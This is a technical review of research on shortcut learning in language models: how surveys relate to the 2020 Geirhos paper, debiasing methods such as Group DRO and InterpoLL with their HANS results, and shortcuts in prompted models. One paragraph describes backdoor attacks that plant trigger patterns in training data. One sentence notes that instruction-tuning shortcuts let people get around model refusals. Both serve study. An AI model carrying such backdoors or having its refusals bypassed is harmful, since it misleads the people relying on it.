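In the early 2020s, developers usually built a language system by fine-tuning a model such as BERT on one task. Several surveys from that time grouped research on the weaknesses of these systems under the heading of shortcuts or robustness. They share much of their vocabulary with the 2020 paper, but this does not show that they took their ideas from it, because terms such as "dataset bias" and "Clever Hans effect" were older and the surveys often draw on the same experiments. Their reference lists and the sentences in which they cite the paper are better evidence of its influence.

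### Shortcuts as one cause of poor robustness

The most direct borrowing is in a survey that deals with shortcuts only briefly. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, reviewed robustness across natural language processing (NLP), including translation, parsing and summarisation as well as NLI and question answering. They consider a model f that has trained on examples from a distribution D and faces examples (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′. Its robust accuracy is

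E over (x′, y′) from D′ of [f(x′) = y′],

which is the share of the new examples that it gets right. Researchers can create D′ by altering existing examples, or they can use natural differences, such as those between dialects.

Robust accuracy does not depend on why a model fails. A model that was never trained on the vocabulary of a new language will score badly without having taken a shortcut. Wang and colleagues use spurious features to explain failures, citing Geirhos and colleagues. They write that such features correlate with the labels but "fail to transfer to more challenging test conditions". Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts in almost the same words in their abstract.

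The meaning changed slightly, however, because the sentence in the 2020 paper is about decision rules and the one in the survey is about features. Wang and colleagues also add a condition from other authors, that a spurious feature does not causally affect the label. This would exclude some familiar cues, such as the word "not" in a hypothesis. Adding "not" often changes the right answer, so it does affect the label, but a model can still misuse it. Wang and colleagues also quote a definition by Tu and colleagues that is closer to the 2020 one, in which the fault is a prediction rule that works for most examples but not in general.

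Their other citation of the 2020 paper is less informative. They list the paper as one of three works that measure robustness across NLP tasks, although most of its examples are images.

Wang and colleagues mainly add a comparison between images and text. An attacker can change a pixel's value very slightly but has to replace a whole word or character. People can usually see that change, so an attack on text has to preserve the meaning instead of being invisible. Texts can also contain words that never occurred in training, whereas new photographs use the same range of pixel values as the training photographs. An o.o.d. test on a text with new words may therefore measure missing vocabulary as well as reliance on shortcuts.

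They also note that robustness is harder to define when a model writes free text, because there is no reliable way to score the result. The 2020 taxonomy has the same limitation. Each of its steps assumes that somebody can tell whether an output is right, which is easier for a label than for a summary.

### Useless, robust and non-robust features

The survey by Du and colleagues is mainly about shortcuts. It first appeared in 2022, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a revised version in January 2024. The survey mostly covers models like BERT and RoBERTa, although its title refers to large language models, and the revision says it focuses on models with fewer than a billion parameters. It concentrates on NLI, question answering and reading comprehension. The 2022 version explains that these tasks require high-level understanding and so suffer most from shortcuts.

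Du and colleagues divide features into three groups:

- Useless features are not defined in the text, but a diagram shows them as helping with neither i.i.d. nor o.o.d. data.
- Non-robust features help on i.i.d. test data but fail on o.o.d. data, and make the model vulnerable to adversarial attacks.
- Robust features represent high-level understanding of meaning and still work when the input changes.

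They define shortcut learning as heavy reliance on non-robust features and a failure to learn robust ones.

The 2022 version credits this scheme to Ilyas and colleagues' study of adversarial images, but the revision drops the credit. Du and colleagues also use the scheme's terms differently. For Ilyas and colleagues, non-robust features were mostly faint patterns that an attacker could reverse with a small change. Du and colleagues apply the term to words that any reader can see, and to failures on new datasets that no attacker has altered.

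A feature can be robust in one of these two ways but not the other. In the stars-and-moons task, a rule that counts white pixels would still work after an attack that slightly changed every pixel's brightness, but it would fail on a new distribution in which the shapes had different sizes. The three groups do not include a separate one for such features.

Classifying features rather than decision rules causes another problem. The 2020 paper also names features, but it defines them by the decision rules that use them. In natural language inference, a model can treat "not" as a sign of contradiction wherever it appears, or it can work out how the word changes the meaning of the sentence. Only the first rule is a shortcut, so calling "not" a non-robust feature wrongly suggests that a good model should ignore it.

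### Four kinds of bias in language data

Du and colleagues name four representative biases that supply non-robust features: lexical, overlap, position and style bias. In the 2020 paper's terms, these are kinds of shortcut opportunity.

Lexical bias is a link between a label and particular words, mostly function words, negations and numbers. In an example from the earlier study of word counts by Du and colleagues (2021), the premise mentions increasing national saving to 19, and the hypothesis is that national savings are 18 now. The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment with a probability of 0.67. The researchers blame the number 18, which their attribution method marked as influential. A single attribution illustrates lexical bias but does not prove that the number caused the error.

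Overlap bias can occur when a task has two texts, such as a question and a passage. Ho and colleagues give an example from SQuAD in which the question is what one has to find to determine whether a geological fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. The passage says, in nearly the same words, that "finding the key bed" may help determine this. A model can find the matching sentence and copy "the key bed" without knowing what a key bed or a thrust fault is.

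Position bias means that the answers in the training data tend to be in the same place. The survey's example is a question-answering dataset in which every answer is in the same sentence of its passage, such as the first. The example comes from an experiment by Ko and colleagues, who trained models only on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the first sentence. The models then did much worse on SQuAD's ordinary development set. Because Ko and colleagues selected the questions, the experiment mainly shows that models will learn such a cue if the data contain it, although Ho and colleagues cite it as showing that SQuAD has a position bias.

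Style bias is a link between a label and the way a text is written. For instance, if most negative reviews in a collection were informal and most positive ones formal, a model could learn to judge the tone instead of the opinion. Du and colleagues cite as evidence for this bias a study of attacks that rewrite a text in another style. The study supports the claim that style can mislead models better than it supports the claim that ordinary datasets contain many accidental links between style and labels.

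The list helps people who build datasets decide where to look for shortcuts. It is not complete, and Du and colleagues note that even experts do not know all the biases in a language task. Later researchers have used other lists. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), a benchmark for text classification, divides shortcuts into occurrence, style and concept. It has no category for overlap between two texts, as one would expect, since text classification usually involves only one. The test suite by Yuan and colleagues covers six types of shortcut.

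Some shortcuts are planted deliberately. In a backdoor attack, somebody adds an easily learned pattern to the training data so that the model will respond to it later. Du and colleagues give the examples of an unusual quotation mark and a change of writing style. A model's owner can use the same method as a watermark, by training the model to give a particular response to a secret pattern. If the model turns up in someone else's product, that response is evidence of where it came from. Whoever plants these shortcuts intends the model to learn them, so the definition of the intended solution depends on whose intentions count.

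### Causes arranged by stage of training

Geirhos and colleagues divided inductive bias into architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. A fine-tuned language model is trained first on general text and then on examples of the task, and each round has its own data and loss. Du and colleagues instead group the causes of shortcuts under the training datasets, the pretrained model and the fine-tuning process.

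They blame crowdsourcing for most of the problems in the datasets. Besides annotation artefacts, they describe collection artefacts, which are imbalances between features and labels. They note that entailed hypotheses in NLI are shorter on average than neutral ones, and infer that writers tend to delete words from the premise, which produces overlap bias. Deletion can explain only some of the data, since fewer than a tenth of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise.

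For the pretrained model, they discuss its size and pretraining task. In the studies they cite, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had a smaller gap between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy than the base versions. Models compressed to save memory and computing time were less robust than the originals. Compression can happen after the original training, so the 2020 list of four causes does not obviously cover it.

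The pretraining tasks differ as follows:

| Model | Pretraining task |
|---|---|
| BERT | Fill in hidden words, and judge whether one passage follows another |
| RoBERTa | Fill in hidden words, with a changing choice of which words to hide |
| ELECTRA | Tell original words from replacements made by another network |

RoBERTa and ELECTRA did better than BERT on ANLI, and RoBERTa-base was about 20 per cent more accurate than BERT-base on HANS. Du and colleagues suggest that the pretraining tasks may have given the models different inductive biases. But RoBERTa also trained on far more text than BERT, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the task. Chance may also contribute, since HANS scores vary widely even between fine-tuned copies of BERT.

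Du and colleagues emphasise that, during fine-tuning, models prefer simple features and learn shortcuts early. They also report that longer fine-tuning can greatly improve generalisation. These findings are compatible because a model that has learned a shortcut can still learn from examples where the shortcut fails. However, the cow-and-camel experiment showed that a model can also memorise those examples and keep the shortcut.

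In discussing the theory behind this, the revised survey wrongly attributes gradient starvation to a 2022 paper by Vardi and colleagues on why gradient methods find non-robust networks, although the term dates from 2018.

Du and colleagues also concluded more broadly that purely data-driven training is not enough for high-level language understanding and needs to be combined with domain knowledge. Geirhos and colleagues were more optimistic and wrote that deep networks certainly have the potential to solve complex challenges. Yuan and colleagues later found that large language models rely on shortcuts to different degrees, but that this reliance still significantly impaired their performance.

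### What corresponds to the 2020 scheme

The table matches the parts of the 2020 paper with the closest parts of the survey by Du and colleagues. Matched parts have a similar role, but one did not necessarily come from the other.

| 2020 paper | Survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative features | Useless features | The survey does not define them in its text |
| Overfitting features | None | The step is missing |
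| Shortcut features | Non-robust features | The survey adds vulnerability to attack |
| Intended features | Robust features | Understanding of meaning replaces the designers' intention |
| Shortcut opportunities | Lexical, overlap, position and style bias | The survey sorts them by type of cue |
| Feature combination | Preference for simple features and frequent words | The survey has no separate account of how features combine |
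| Architecture | Model size | The survey compares similar architectures |
| Training data | Skewed datasets | The survey emphasises crowdsourcing |
| Loss function | Pretraining task | The survey emphasises the first round of training |
| Optimiser | Course of fine-tuning | The survey emphasises the order of learning |
| Rats and students | A footnote on Clever Hans in the revision | The survey does not develop the comparison |

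The survey by Du and colleagues has no step for overfitting, so it cannot clearly separate memorising examples from learning a shortcut. They write that models which merely memorise "superficial patterns" can do acceptably on an i.i.d. test. This is true of a model that has learned a pattern such as "nobody means contradiction", which also holds for new examples, but not of one that has only stored its training examples.

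The omission probably mattered little for models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, because the dataset has almost 400,000 training examples and BERT does well on its usual test. It matters more for small datasets, such as the one Niven and Kao studied, which has 1,210 training arguments. It also matters when a model can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut.

The comparisons with animals and students had a practical purpose in the 2020 paper. Geirhos and colleagues use the rats in the maze to introduce Morgan's Canon, the rule against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. They use the students to show how tests affect learning, pointing out that Bob is unlikely to change how he studies as long as it earns him good grades. Du and colleagues call for harder test sets, but they have no equivalent of Morgan's Canon for interpreting good results.

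The survey also omits the point that the intended solution depends on what people want. Geirhos and colleagues say that it is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. Du and colleagues equate robust features with the understanding of meaning, and so assume the same kind of intended solution for all their tasks. This is reasonable for NLI, but less so for a task such as identifying who wrote a text, where the designers may want a model to use style.

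### Whether Du and colleagues drew on the 2020 paper

The survey does not cite the 2020 paper in its 2022 version, its revised preprint or its magazine article.

However, at least two of the survey's five authors must have known the 2020 paper. Mengnan Du and Xia Hu also co-wrote the 2021 study of word counts. Du and colleagues cite the 2020 paper in the first paragraph of that study, along with Gururangan and colleagues, for the claim that language models tend to exploit dataset biases instead of learning to understand and reason.

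The survey took some material from the 2021 study. Both state, in almost the same words, that the NLI performance of models like BERT could be mainly explained by cues such as "not", "do" and "is". Both cite Niven and Kao, and Gururangan and colleagues, but neither source shows this. Niven and Kao found these cues in the argument task, not in NLI, and Gururangan and colleagues tested NLI models from before BERT. The 2020 paper also uses the BERT example, but it describes the task correctly and claims only that the word "not" was enough to beat chance. The survey's version therefore probably came from the 2021 study rather than the 2020 paper.

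Other similarities are harder to trace. Du and colleagues write that some models have solved the dataset rather than the underlying task, which resembles the distinction Geirhos and colleagues make between a dataset and an underlying ability. But the 2020 paper cites earlier work for that distinction, so Du and colleagues could have taken it directly from that work.

The 2020 paper may well have influenced the survey indirectly, through the 2021 study, especially the survey's use of "shortcut learning" as a general name for these failures. But there is no good evidence that the survey's more specific ideas came from the 2020 paper. The survey's 2022 version cites a different source for the three groups of features, and studies of language models for the four biases and most of the causes.

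### Reading comprehension and dataset bias

In their survey of reading comprehension, Ho and colleagues list the 2020 paper among earlier surveys of shortcuts, next to the one by Du and colleagues, and say that these cover a wider range of tasks or fields. They also cite the 2020 paper as one of three sources for their definition of an adversarial example, which is an example designed to mislead models but not people. This definition includes the visible distractor sentences of Jia and Liang, whereas the 2020 paper mainly describes tiny changes to images.

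Ho and colleagues define a shortcut, without citing a source, as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model do well on a task without acquiring all the intended knowledge. The word "intended" recalls the 2020 paper, but Geirhos and colleagues call such a correlation a shortcut opportunity, which can exist even if no model uses it. Ho and colleagues also treat poor performance on out-of-distribution data as the most important side effect rather than as part of the definition. Their definition could therefore cover a cue that works in every available dataset, like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

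Ho and colleagues call the correlation a reasoning shortcut if the task was supposed to require reasoning. The term predates the 2020 paper. Jiang and Bansal used it in 2019 for questions that were meant to require information from several paragraphs but that models could answer by matching words.

The three surveys also use "robustness" in different ways. Ho and colleagues use it only for performance under adversarial attack and call performance on out-of-distribution data "generalisation". Wang and colleagues use "robustness" for both, and Du and colleagues call a feature non-robust when it fails under either condition. A model that resists distractor sentences but fails on questions from a new source would be robust by Ho and colleagues' definition and only partly robust by Wang and colleagues'.

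Ho and colleagues cover only reading comprehension, so they can say more about how realistic the evidence is. They list 15 methods of altering reading-comprehension examples and judge that only six produce examples that could occur naturally. Most of these six change the question or the answer options. They classify all the methods that add sentences to the passage as unnatural. Failures on unnatural examples can still expose a shortcut, but they don't reliably show how often it would cause errors in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues also complain that reading comprehension has too few public challenge sets, which makes it hard to compare methods or measure progress.

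*Shortcut Learning Explanations for Deep Natural Language Processing* (Dogra, Verma and colleagues, 2024) focuses on bias in datasets. It divides the research into four topics: the factors behind shortcut learning, the origins of bias, methods of detecting bias and ways to reduce it. It describes shortcuts as dataset biases and artefacts that language models exploit to make predictions, so the term covers both a property of the data and the model's use of it.

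The abstract by Dogra and colleagues is very similar to that of the survey by Du and colleagues. Both refer to "dataset bias and artifacts as shortcuts for prediction" and say that this has harmed the models' "generalizability and adversarial robustness". The 2022 version of the Du survey had "OOD generalization" instead of "generalizability", so the revised version is the closest match. The wording suggests that Dogra and colleagues drew on the Du survey, whose link to the 2020 paper is indirect.

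## Methods for reducing shortcut use and their results

Geirhos and colleagues named several lines of research that might reduce networks' reliance on shortcuts. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, as in the stylised version of ImageNet. Domain generalisation trains a model on several sources of data so that it will work on a new one. Causal and generative models represent how the data arise, not only what distinguishes the labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classes the 2020 paper as a survey of what shortcuts are and where they come from rather than how to mitigate them.

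Later surveys list dozens of methods for reducing shortcut use. Training data usually contain a few examples on which the shortcut fails, and many of the methods give those examples more influence.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare exceptions to a shortcut have little effect on it. If 95 per cent of the training images in a set like Waterbirds have the expected background, a rule that uses only the background is right for 95 per cent of images overall but for none in the worst group. A rule that identifies the bird and is right 90 per cent of the time in every group has lower average accuracy but much higher accuracy in the worst group.

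Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, favours the second rule. If L_g is the average loss in group g, the method looks for the network that minimises

max over g of L_g.

The background rule has a worst-group error of 1.00 and an average error of 0.05, while the bird rule has 0.10 for both. A low worst-group loss guarantees a low average loss on any mixture of the groups, because that average cannot exceed the highest loss among the groups.

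The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the current loss on that group and η controls how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each example changes the network in proportion to its group's weight, so a group with a high loss gains influence until the network improves on it.

Group DRO does little if the network memorises the training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent. It made no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the shortcut was gender. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong for Waterbirds, which stopped the network from fitting every training example.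 Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 per cent with group DRO but fell to 21.3 per cent with ordinary training under the same penalty.

They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. Accuracy falls more between training and test for small groups, so the formula adds more to their loss. A group one-sixteenth the size of another gets four times the addition. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5 per cent.

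The table shows results after a wider search for good settings. "Balanced sampling" draws examples from every group equally often. Each MultiNLI group combined a label with the presence or absence of a negation word.

| | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
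| CelebA, average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Balanced sampling alone gave most of the improvement on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, it slightly reduced performance on the worst group, so Group DRO's changing weights mattered more there.

Group DRO lowered average accuracy on every dataset, though by only 1.4 points on MultiNLI. Some loss is expected, because the background helps predict the label when the test data resemble the training data. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call the trade-off between worst-group and average performance irreconcilable. They also question whether removing spurious correlations is always a good strategy, since a grass field is useful context for recognising a cow.

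The guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of the chosen groups, not changes within a group, such as the different mix of species in the 2025 version of Waterbirds.

### Training alongside a biased model

A product of experts uses a second model that relies on the shortcut, such as an NLI classifier that receives only the hypothesis. Researchers usually train this bias-only model first and then freeze it. If it gives the labels the probabilities b, and the main model gives them the probabilities p, the main model trains on the loss of the combination

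p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, so p̂ is about (0.89, 0.07, 0.04).

If the correct label is entailment, the loss is 0.12, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. The bias already accounts for this example, so it has little effect on training. If the correct label is neutral, the loss is 2.7 instead of 1.2, so the main model learns more from an example where the bias is misleading. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and use p alone.

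The original method requires someone to know which bias to build into the second model. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by using a very small language model as the second model, on the theory that it could learn little except shortcuts. This model, TinyBERT, scored 67 per cent on MultiNLI. It had 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model, BERT-base.

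They examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. In 43 per cent, it had predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43 per cent, it had predicted entailment when the two sentences had high word overlap. These are the two best-known shortcuts in the dataset, and TinyBERT had learned them without being trained specifically to detect them.

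With TinyBERT as the bias-only model, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 26.7 to 56.4 per cent. Its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 98.1 to 81.1 per cent, and on MultiNLI from 84.5 to 81.4. Adding some of the ordinary loss back into training restored some of this accuracy but reduced accuracy on the non-entailed pairs to 41.4 per cent.

### Filtering, counterfactual examples and environments

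Dataset filtering removes examples that contain an artefact. In adversarial filtering, the dataset's makers use a committee of strong baseline models to find examples that are easy to solve from artefacts, and leave those examples out. Du and colleagues point out in their survey that a filtered dataset may still contain patterns that people find hard to identify.

Counterfactual data augmentation instead adds examples to the training data. "Nobody is in the park" contradicts a premise about children playing there, but follows from the premise "The park is empty". If a dataset includes enough pairs of the second kind, "nobody" no longer predicts the label. One method in the survey by Du and colleagues does something similar automatically. It masks the words that should determine the label to make a counterfactual, masks other words to make a version that keeps its meaning for the task, and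 trains the model to treat the two versions differently.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares several training environments, such as data from different hospitals. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In Colored MNIST, the best classifier based on colour should be 80 per cent confident in one group of training images and 90 per cent confident in the other, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. The digit's shape is equally reliable in both groups, so the method favours shape, even though colour is more accurate in training.

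All these methods need variation in the data. The stars-and-moons images contained no exceptions to the location rule, so Group DRO and a product of experts would have had nothing to emphasise. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, tested what happens when a real dataset has few exceptions. They grouped similar MultiNLI examples and treated those with a minority label in their group as counterexamples. They removed the counterexamples from the training set, leaving 79 per cent of it, and tested RoBERTa-large on the counterexamples in the test data.

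| Training data and method | Accuracy on test counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Full training set | 71.9 |
| Counterexamples removed | 50.5 |
| Counterexamples removed, debiasing loss | 50.7 |
| Counterexamples removed, filtering | 51.4 |

The debiasing loss gave less weight to examples that a biased model found easy, and the filter kept the third of the examples on which the model's confidence varied most during training. Neither made much difference. Putting back a fifth of the counterexamples recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but even putting back 70 per cent did not recover all of it. Reif and Schwartz conclude that researchers need better methods of learning from biased data as well as better data. They also argue that filtering can make such methods harder to develop, because it leaves subtle biases whose effect nobody can measure.

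### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

Group labels require a person to suspect the shortcut and mark it in every training example. Several methods try to automatically find the examples where the shortcut fails. Just Train Twice trains one model normally, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using data in which the shortcut is less useful.

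Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, introduced a method called InterpoLL. A small model sorts the training examples into those it gets right (the majority) and those it gets wrong (the minority). During training, the main model replaces its internal representation of each majority example, z₁, with a mixture

z = (1 − λ)z₁ + λz₂,

where z₂ represents a random minority example with the same label and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. An entailed pair with high word overlap might thus take on some features of an entailed pair with a negation. The label stays correct, but the overlap becomes a weaker guide to it. On MultiNLI, the small model found 95.1 per cent of the known minority examples.

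| Method | What researchers need in advance |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example |
| Product of experts, hand-built bias model | The cue or the part of the input that contains it |
| Product of experts, small bias model | No named cue, but a suitable size for the small model |
| Counterfactual data | Which parts of an example should affect the label |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environments in which the shortcut's reliability varies |
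| Just Train Twice | Usually some group labels, to choose the settings |
| Deep feature reweighting | A small set in which the groups are balanced |
| InterpoLL | No group labels |

A method that does not use group labels in training may still need them elsewhere. Ye and colleagues note that many recent methods use a small set of examples with group labels to choose between models or to estimate the groups of the other examples. This is probably why Korakakis and colleagues list Just Train Twice among the methods that require prior information. Similarly, choosing the size of a small bias model by its effect on HANS results would rely on knowledge of the overlap shortcut.

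The same problem arises with newer systems. Wu and Tang's 2026 method gives a coding model less credit for attempts whose internal pattern resembles that of a shortcut, so researchers must find that pattern first.

### Results on HANS

In their survey, Du and colleagues found the results for language disappointing. Debiased models based on BERT-base consistently scored below 70 per cent on HANS, where guessing gives 50. Better pretraining could do more than the debiasing methods of the time. The survey reports that RoBERTa-base with ordinary fine-tuning could outperform BERT-base with a debiasing method. In Reif and Schwartz's experiments, RoBERTa-large with ordinary training scored 78.2 per cent on HANS, though only 56.5 per cent on the non-entailed pairs.

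The 70 per cent limit no longer holds. Korakakis and colleagues ran many of the older methods again with BERT-base. Ordinary training scored 62.4 per cent on HANS, a product of experts 69.7, Group DRO 72.5 and InterpoLL 75.6. InterpoLL's accuracy on MultiNLI was 84.6 per cent, only 0.3 points below that of ordinary training. It also helped larger models and models with other architectures:

| Model | HANS, ordinary training | HANS, InterpoLL |
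|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.4 | 75.6 |
| BERT-large | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.7 | 80.1 |
| T5-3B | 78.9 | 84.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 61.2 | 67.8 |

Without any debiasing, switching from BERT-base to BERT-large raised the score by 11.4 points, slightly more than adding Group DRO to BERT-base did. InterpoLL still added 4 to 7 points to the other models in the table, so a better model and a better training method can complement each other.

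### More bias in the representations

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that debiasing usually makes word overlap easier to extract from a model's internal representations, so a debiased model that does better on HANS has not necessarily stopped representing overlap. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives only a model's internal representation of a sentence pair, to predict whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

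Mendelson and Belinkov used compression to measure how easily the probe could extract this information. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the representation divided by the number needed with it, so a higher value means easier extraction. For MultiNLI, compression was 1.4 for a BERT with random weights, 1.9 after pretraining and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. For the debiased models it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. The debiased model with a compression of 4.9 was right on 74.0 per cent of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, compared with 38.9 per cent for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Compression rose further when they made one of the debiasing methods progressively stronger.

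Two methods were exceptions, reducing compression on SNLI while still improving HANS scores. In another exception, the models with the most extractable bias for negation words in MultiNLI tended to be slightly less robust, though this correlation comes from only seven models.

A bias can become easier to extract from a model without the model using the shortcut more. A model may need to represent overlap well to recognise when it is misleading, and Mendelson and Belinkov accept that the increase in extractability is not necessarily bad. Du and colleagues mention that debiasing may mainly improve the final classification layer. The success of deep feature reweighting supports this explanation, because retraining the last layer can help only if the earlier layers already represent the intended features.

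Korakakis and colleagues repeated the overlap test and obtained a compression of 2.9 for ordinary training, 3.1 for Group DRO, 3.9 for a product of experts and 2.7 for InterpoLL. The results suggest that a method can improve HANS scores without making overlap easier to extract. They do not clearly show that InterpoLL removes information about overlap, because its compression was only 0.2 lower than that of ordinary training and both had standard deviations of 0.3.

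### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Gradient starvation suggests that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, suppressing the strongest one may lead the network to rely on another shortcut instead of the intended feature. The error that the first shortcut had removed returns, and training increases the weights on whatever feature reduces that error most easily.

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied shortcut learning with pictures in which backgrounds and watermarks were both possible cues. A model trained with informative backgrounds did worst on out-of-distribution tests, one trained with informative watermarks did better, and models trained with both fell in between. They infer that removing the weaker cue may leave a model more dependent on the stronger one. Their comparison does not test this directly, but they cite an earlier study in which methods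 that reduced reliance on one shortcut strengthened reliance on others.

Their own method does not require a list of shortcuts. It first trains a model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A second model then learns from the first model's outputs. During this training, the program hides a random 10 to 20 per cent of the positions the second model attends to, so that it cannot always rely on the same cue. Accuracy rose from 77.1 to 80.2 per cent on images with random backgrounds, from 73.6 to 80.4 with random watermarks, and from 74.2 to 78.7 with both. On HANS, BERT's score rose from 61.5 to 70.7 per cent.

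The results were more mixed on PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences that share many words have the same meaning. Accuracy rose from 23.2 to 54.6 per cent on pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2 to 69.8 per cent on pairs with the same meaning. The model had become less likely to label overlapping sentences as equivalent, whether or not they were.

Sanh and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they replaced TinyBERT with a bias-only model of 41 million parameters. The main model then classified 97 per cent of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly, but only 3 per cent of the entailed pairs and 28 per cent of MultiNLI. It had learned something close to the reverse of the overlap rule, which would have looked like a success on a test with only non-entailed pairs.

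## Shortcuts in prompted language models

Most methods for reducing shortcut use change how a model is trained on a task, but people who prompt a language model usually do not train it for the task.

The 2020 definition is harder to apply to prompted models, because it relies on comparing test data with a task's training data, and a prompted model has no such training set. A misleading regularity can come from the pretraining text, from instruction tuning (further training on many tasks written as instructions) or from the examples in the prompt. Researchers have to decide which of these to compare a test with before they can call it i.i.d. or o.o.d. The prompt also has to convey the intended solution, and models do not always infer it from the instruction. Du and colleagues describe a study in which T0 and GPT-3 learned natural language inference as quickly with many of the irrelevant or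 misleading instructions as with helpful ones.

### Instinctive and acquired shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 2020 definition of a shortcut almost word for word and applies it to prompted models. The paper divides shortcuts by origin into instinctive shortcuts, which are preferences a model has before it sees any solved example, and acquired shortcuts, which are patterns it learns from the examples in the prompt.

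| Subtype | Origin | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-label bias | Instinctive | Prefers certain answer words whatever the prompt |
| Context-label bias | Instinctive | Changes its answer with the order or format of the prompt |
| Domain-label bias | Instinctive | Relies on prior knowledge of the subject or task |
| Reasoning-label bias | Instinctive | Takes a superficial answer instead of working through the steps |
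| Lexicon | Acquired | Links a word or symbol in the examples with a label |
| Concept | Acquired | Links a kind of thing, such as cities, with a label |
| Overlap | Acquired | Relies on words that two texts share |
| Position | Acquired | Relies on where a particular piece of text stands |
| Text style | Acquired | Links a way of writing with a label |
| Group dynamics | Acquired | Judges an answer by the other answers or options |

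The sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" describes a visit, but a model with a domain-label bias may label the relation between Gates and Microsoft as "founder" because it learned that association in pretraining. An acquired shortcut can come from the examples in a prompt. If the negative examples mention cities and the positive ones mention countries, the model may label a new sentence negative because it mentions a city.

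The division is useful in practice because a user can rewrite skewed examples but cannot change the pretraining. The subtypes are less clear. Song and colleagues use the Gates example for both vanilla-label and domain-label bias. They classify a model's choice of an odd number because the other options are even as an acquired shortcut, although this requires no solved examples. They also accept that instinctive shortcuts can help a model acquire others.

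Instruction tuning is the least studied of the sources they discuss. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), published a year later, reports an example in which models tie the grammatical structure of a sentence to a subject area, and people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The evidence for GPT-4o and Llama 4 is weaker because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2, the instruction data in question.

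### Biases towards particular answers

The order of the examples in a prompt can by itself decide whether the prompt works. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify other reviews as positive or negative. Reordering the four examples could raise its accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent.

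They traced this instability to three biases. With majority-label bias, the model favours the most common answer in the examples. Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt and can outweigh majority-label bias. When three quarters of the examples were positive but the last was negative, the model called nearly 90 per cent of the reviews negative. Common-token bias favours words that were frequent in pretraining. When the model had to sort texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Song and colleagues assign each bias to a different subtype and class only majority-label bias as acquired.

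The model could often distinguish good reviews from bad ones even when its answers were poor. With one prompt it answered "positive" too readily, but it would have been right on 94 per cent of the reviews if "positive" had required a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues therefore corrected the probabilities instead of the prompt. They replaced the new review with a text that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the model's answer. The corrected answer is the label y with the highest value of

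p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A").

In one prompt, "N/A" scored 61.8 per cent positive. If a real review then scores 60 per cent positive, dividing each score by the corresponding score for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected label is negative. In practice, the correction uses the average of the results for "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol.

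Song and colleagues compare calibration with a product of experts. Both adjust probabilities using an estimate of the bias, but a product of experts multiplies by the estimate during training, while calibration divides by it when the model answers.

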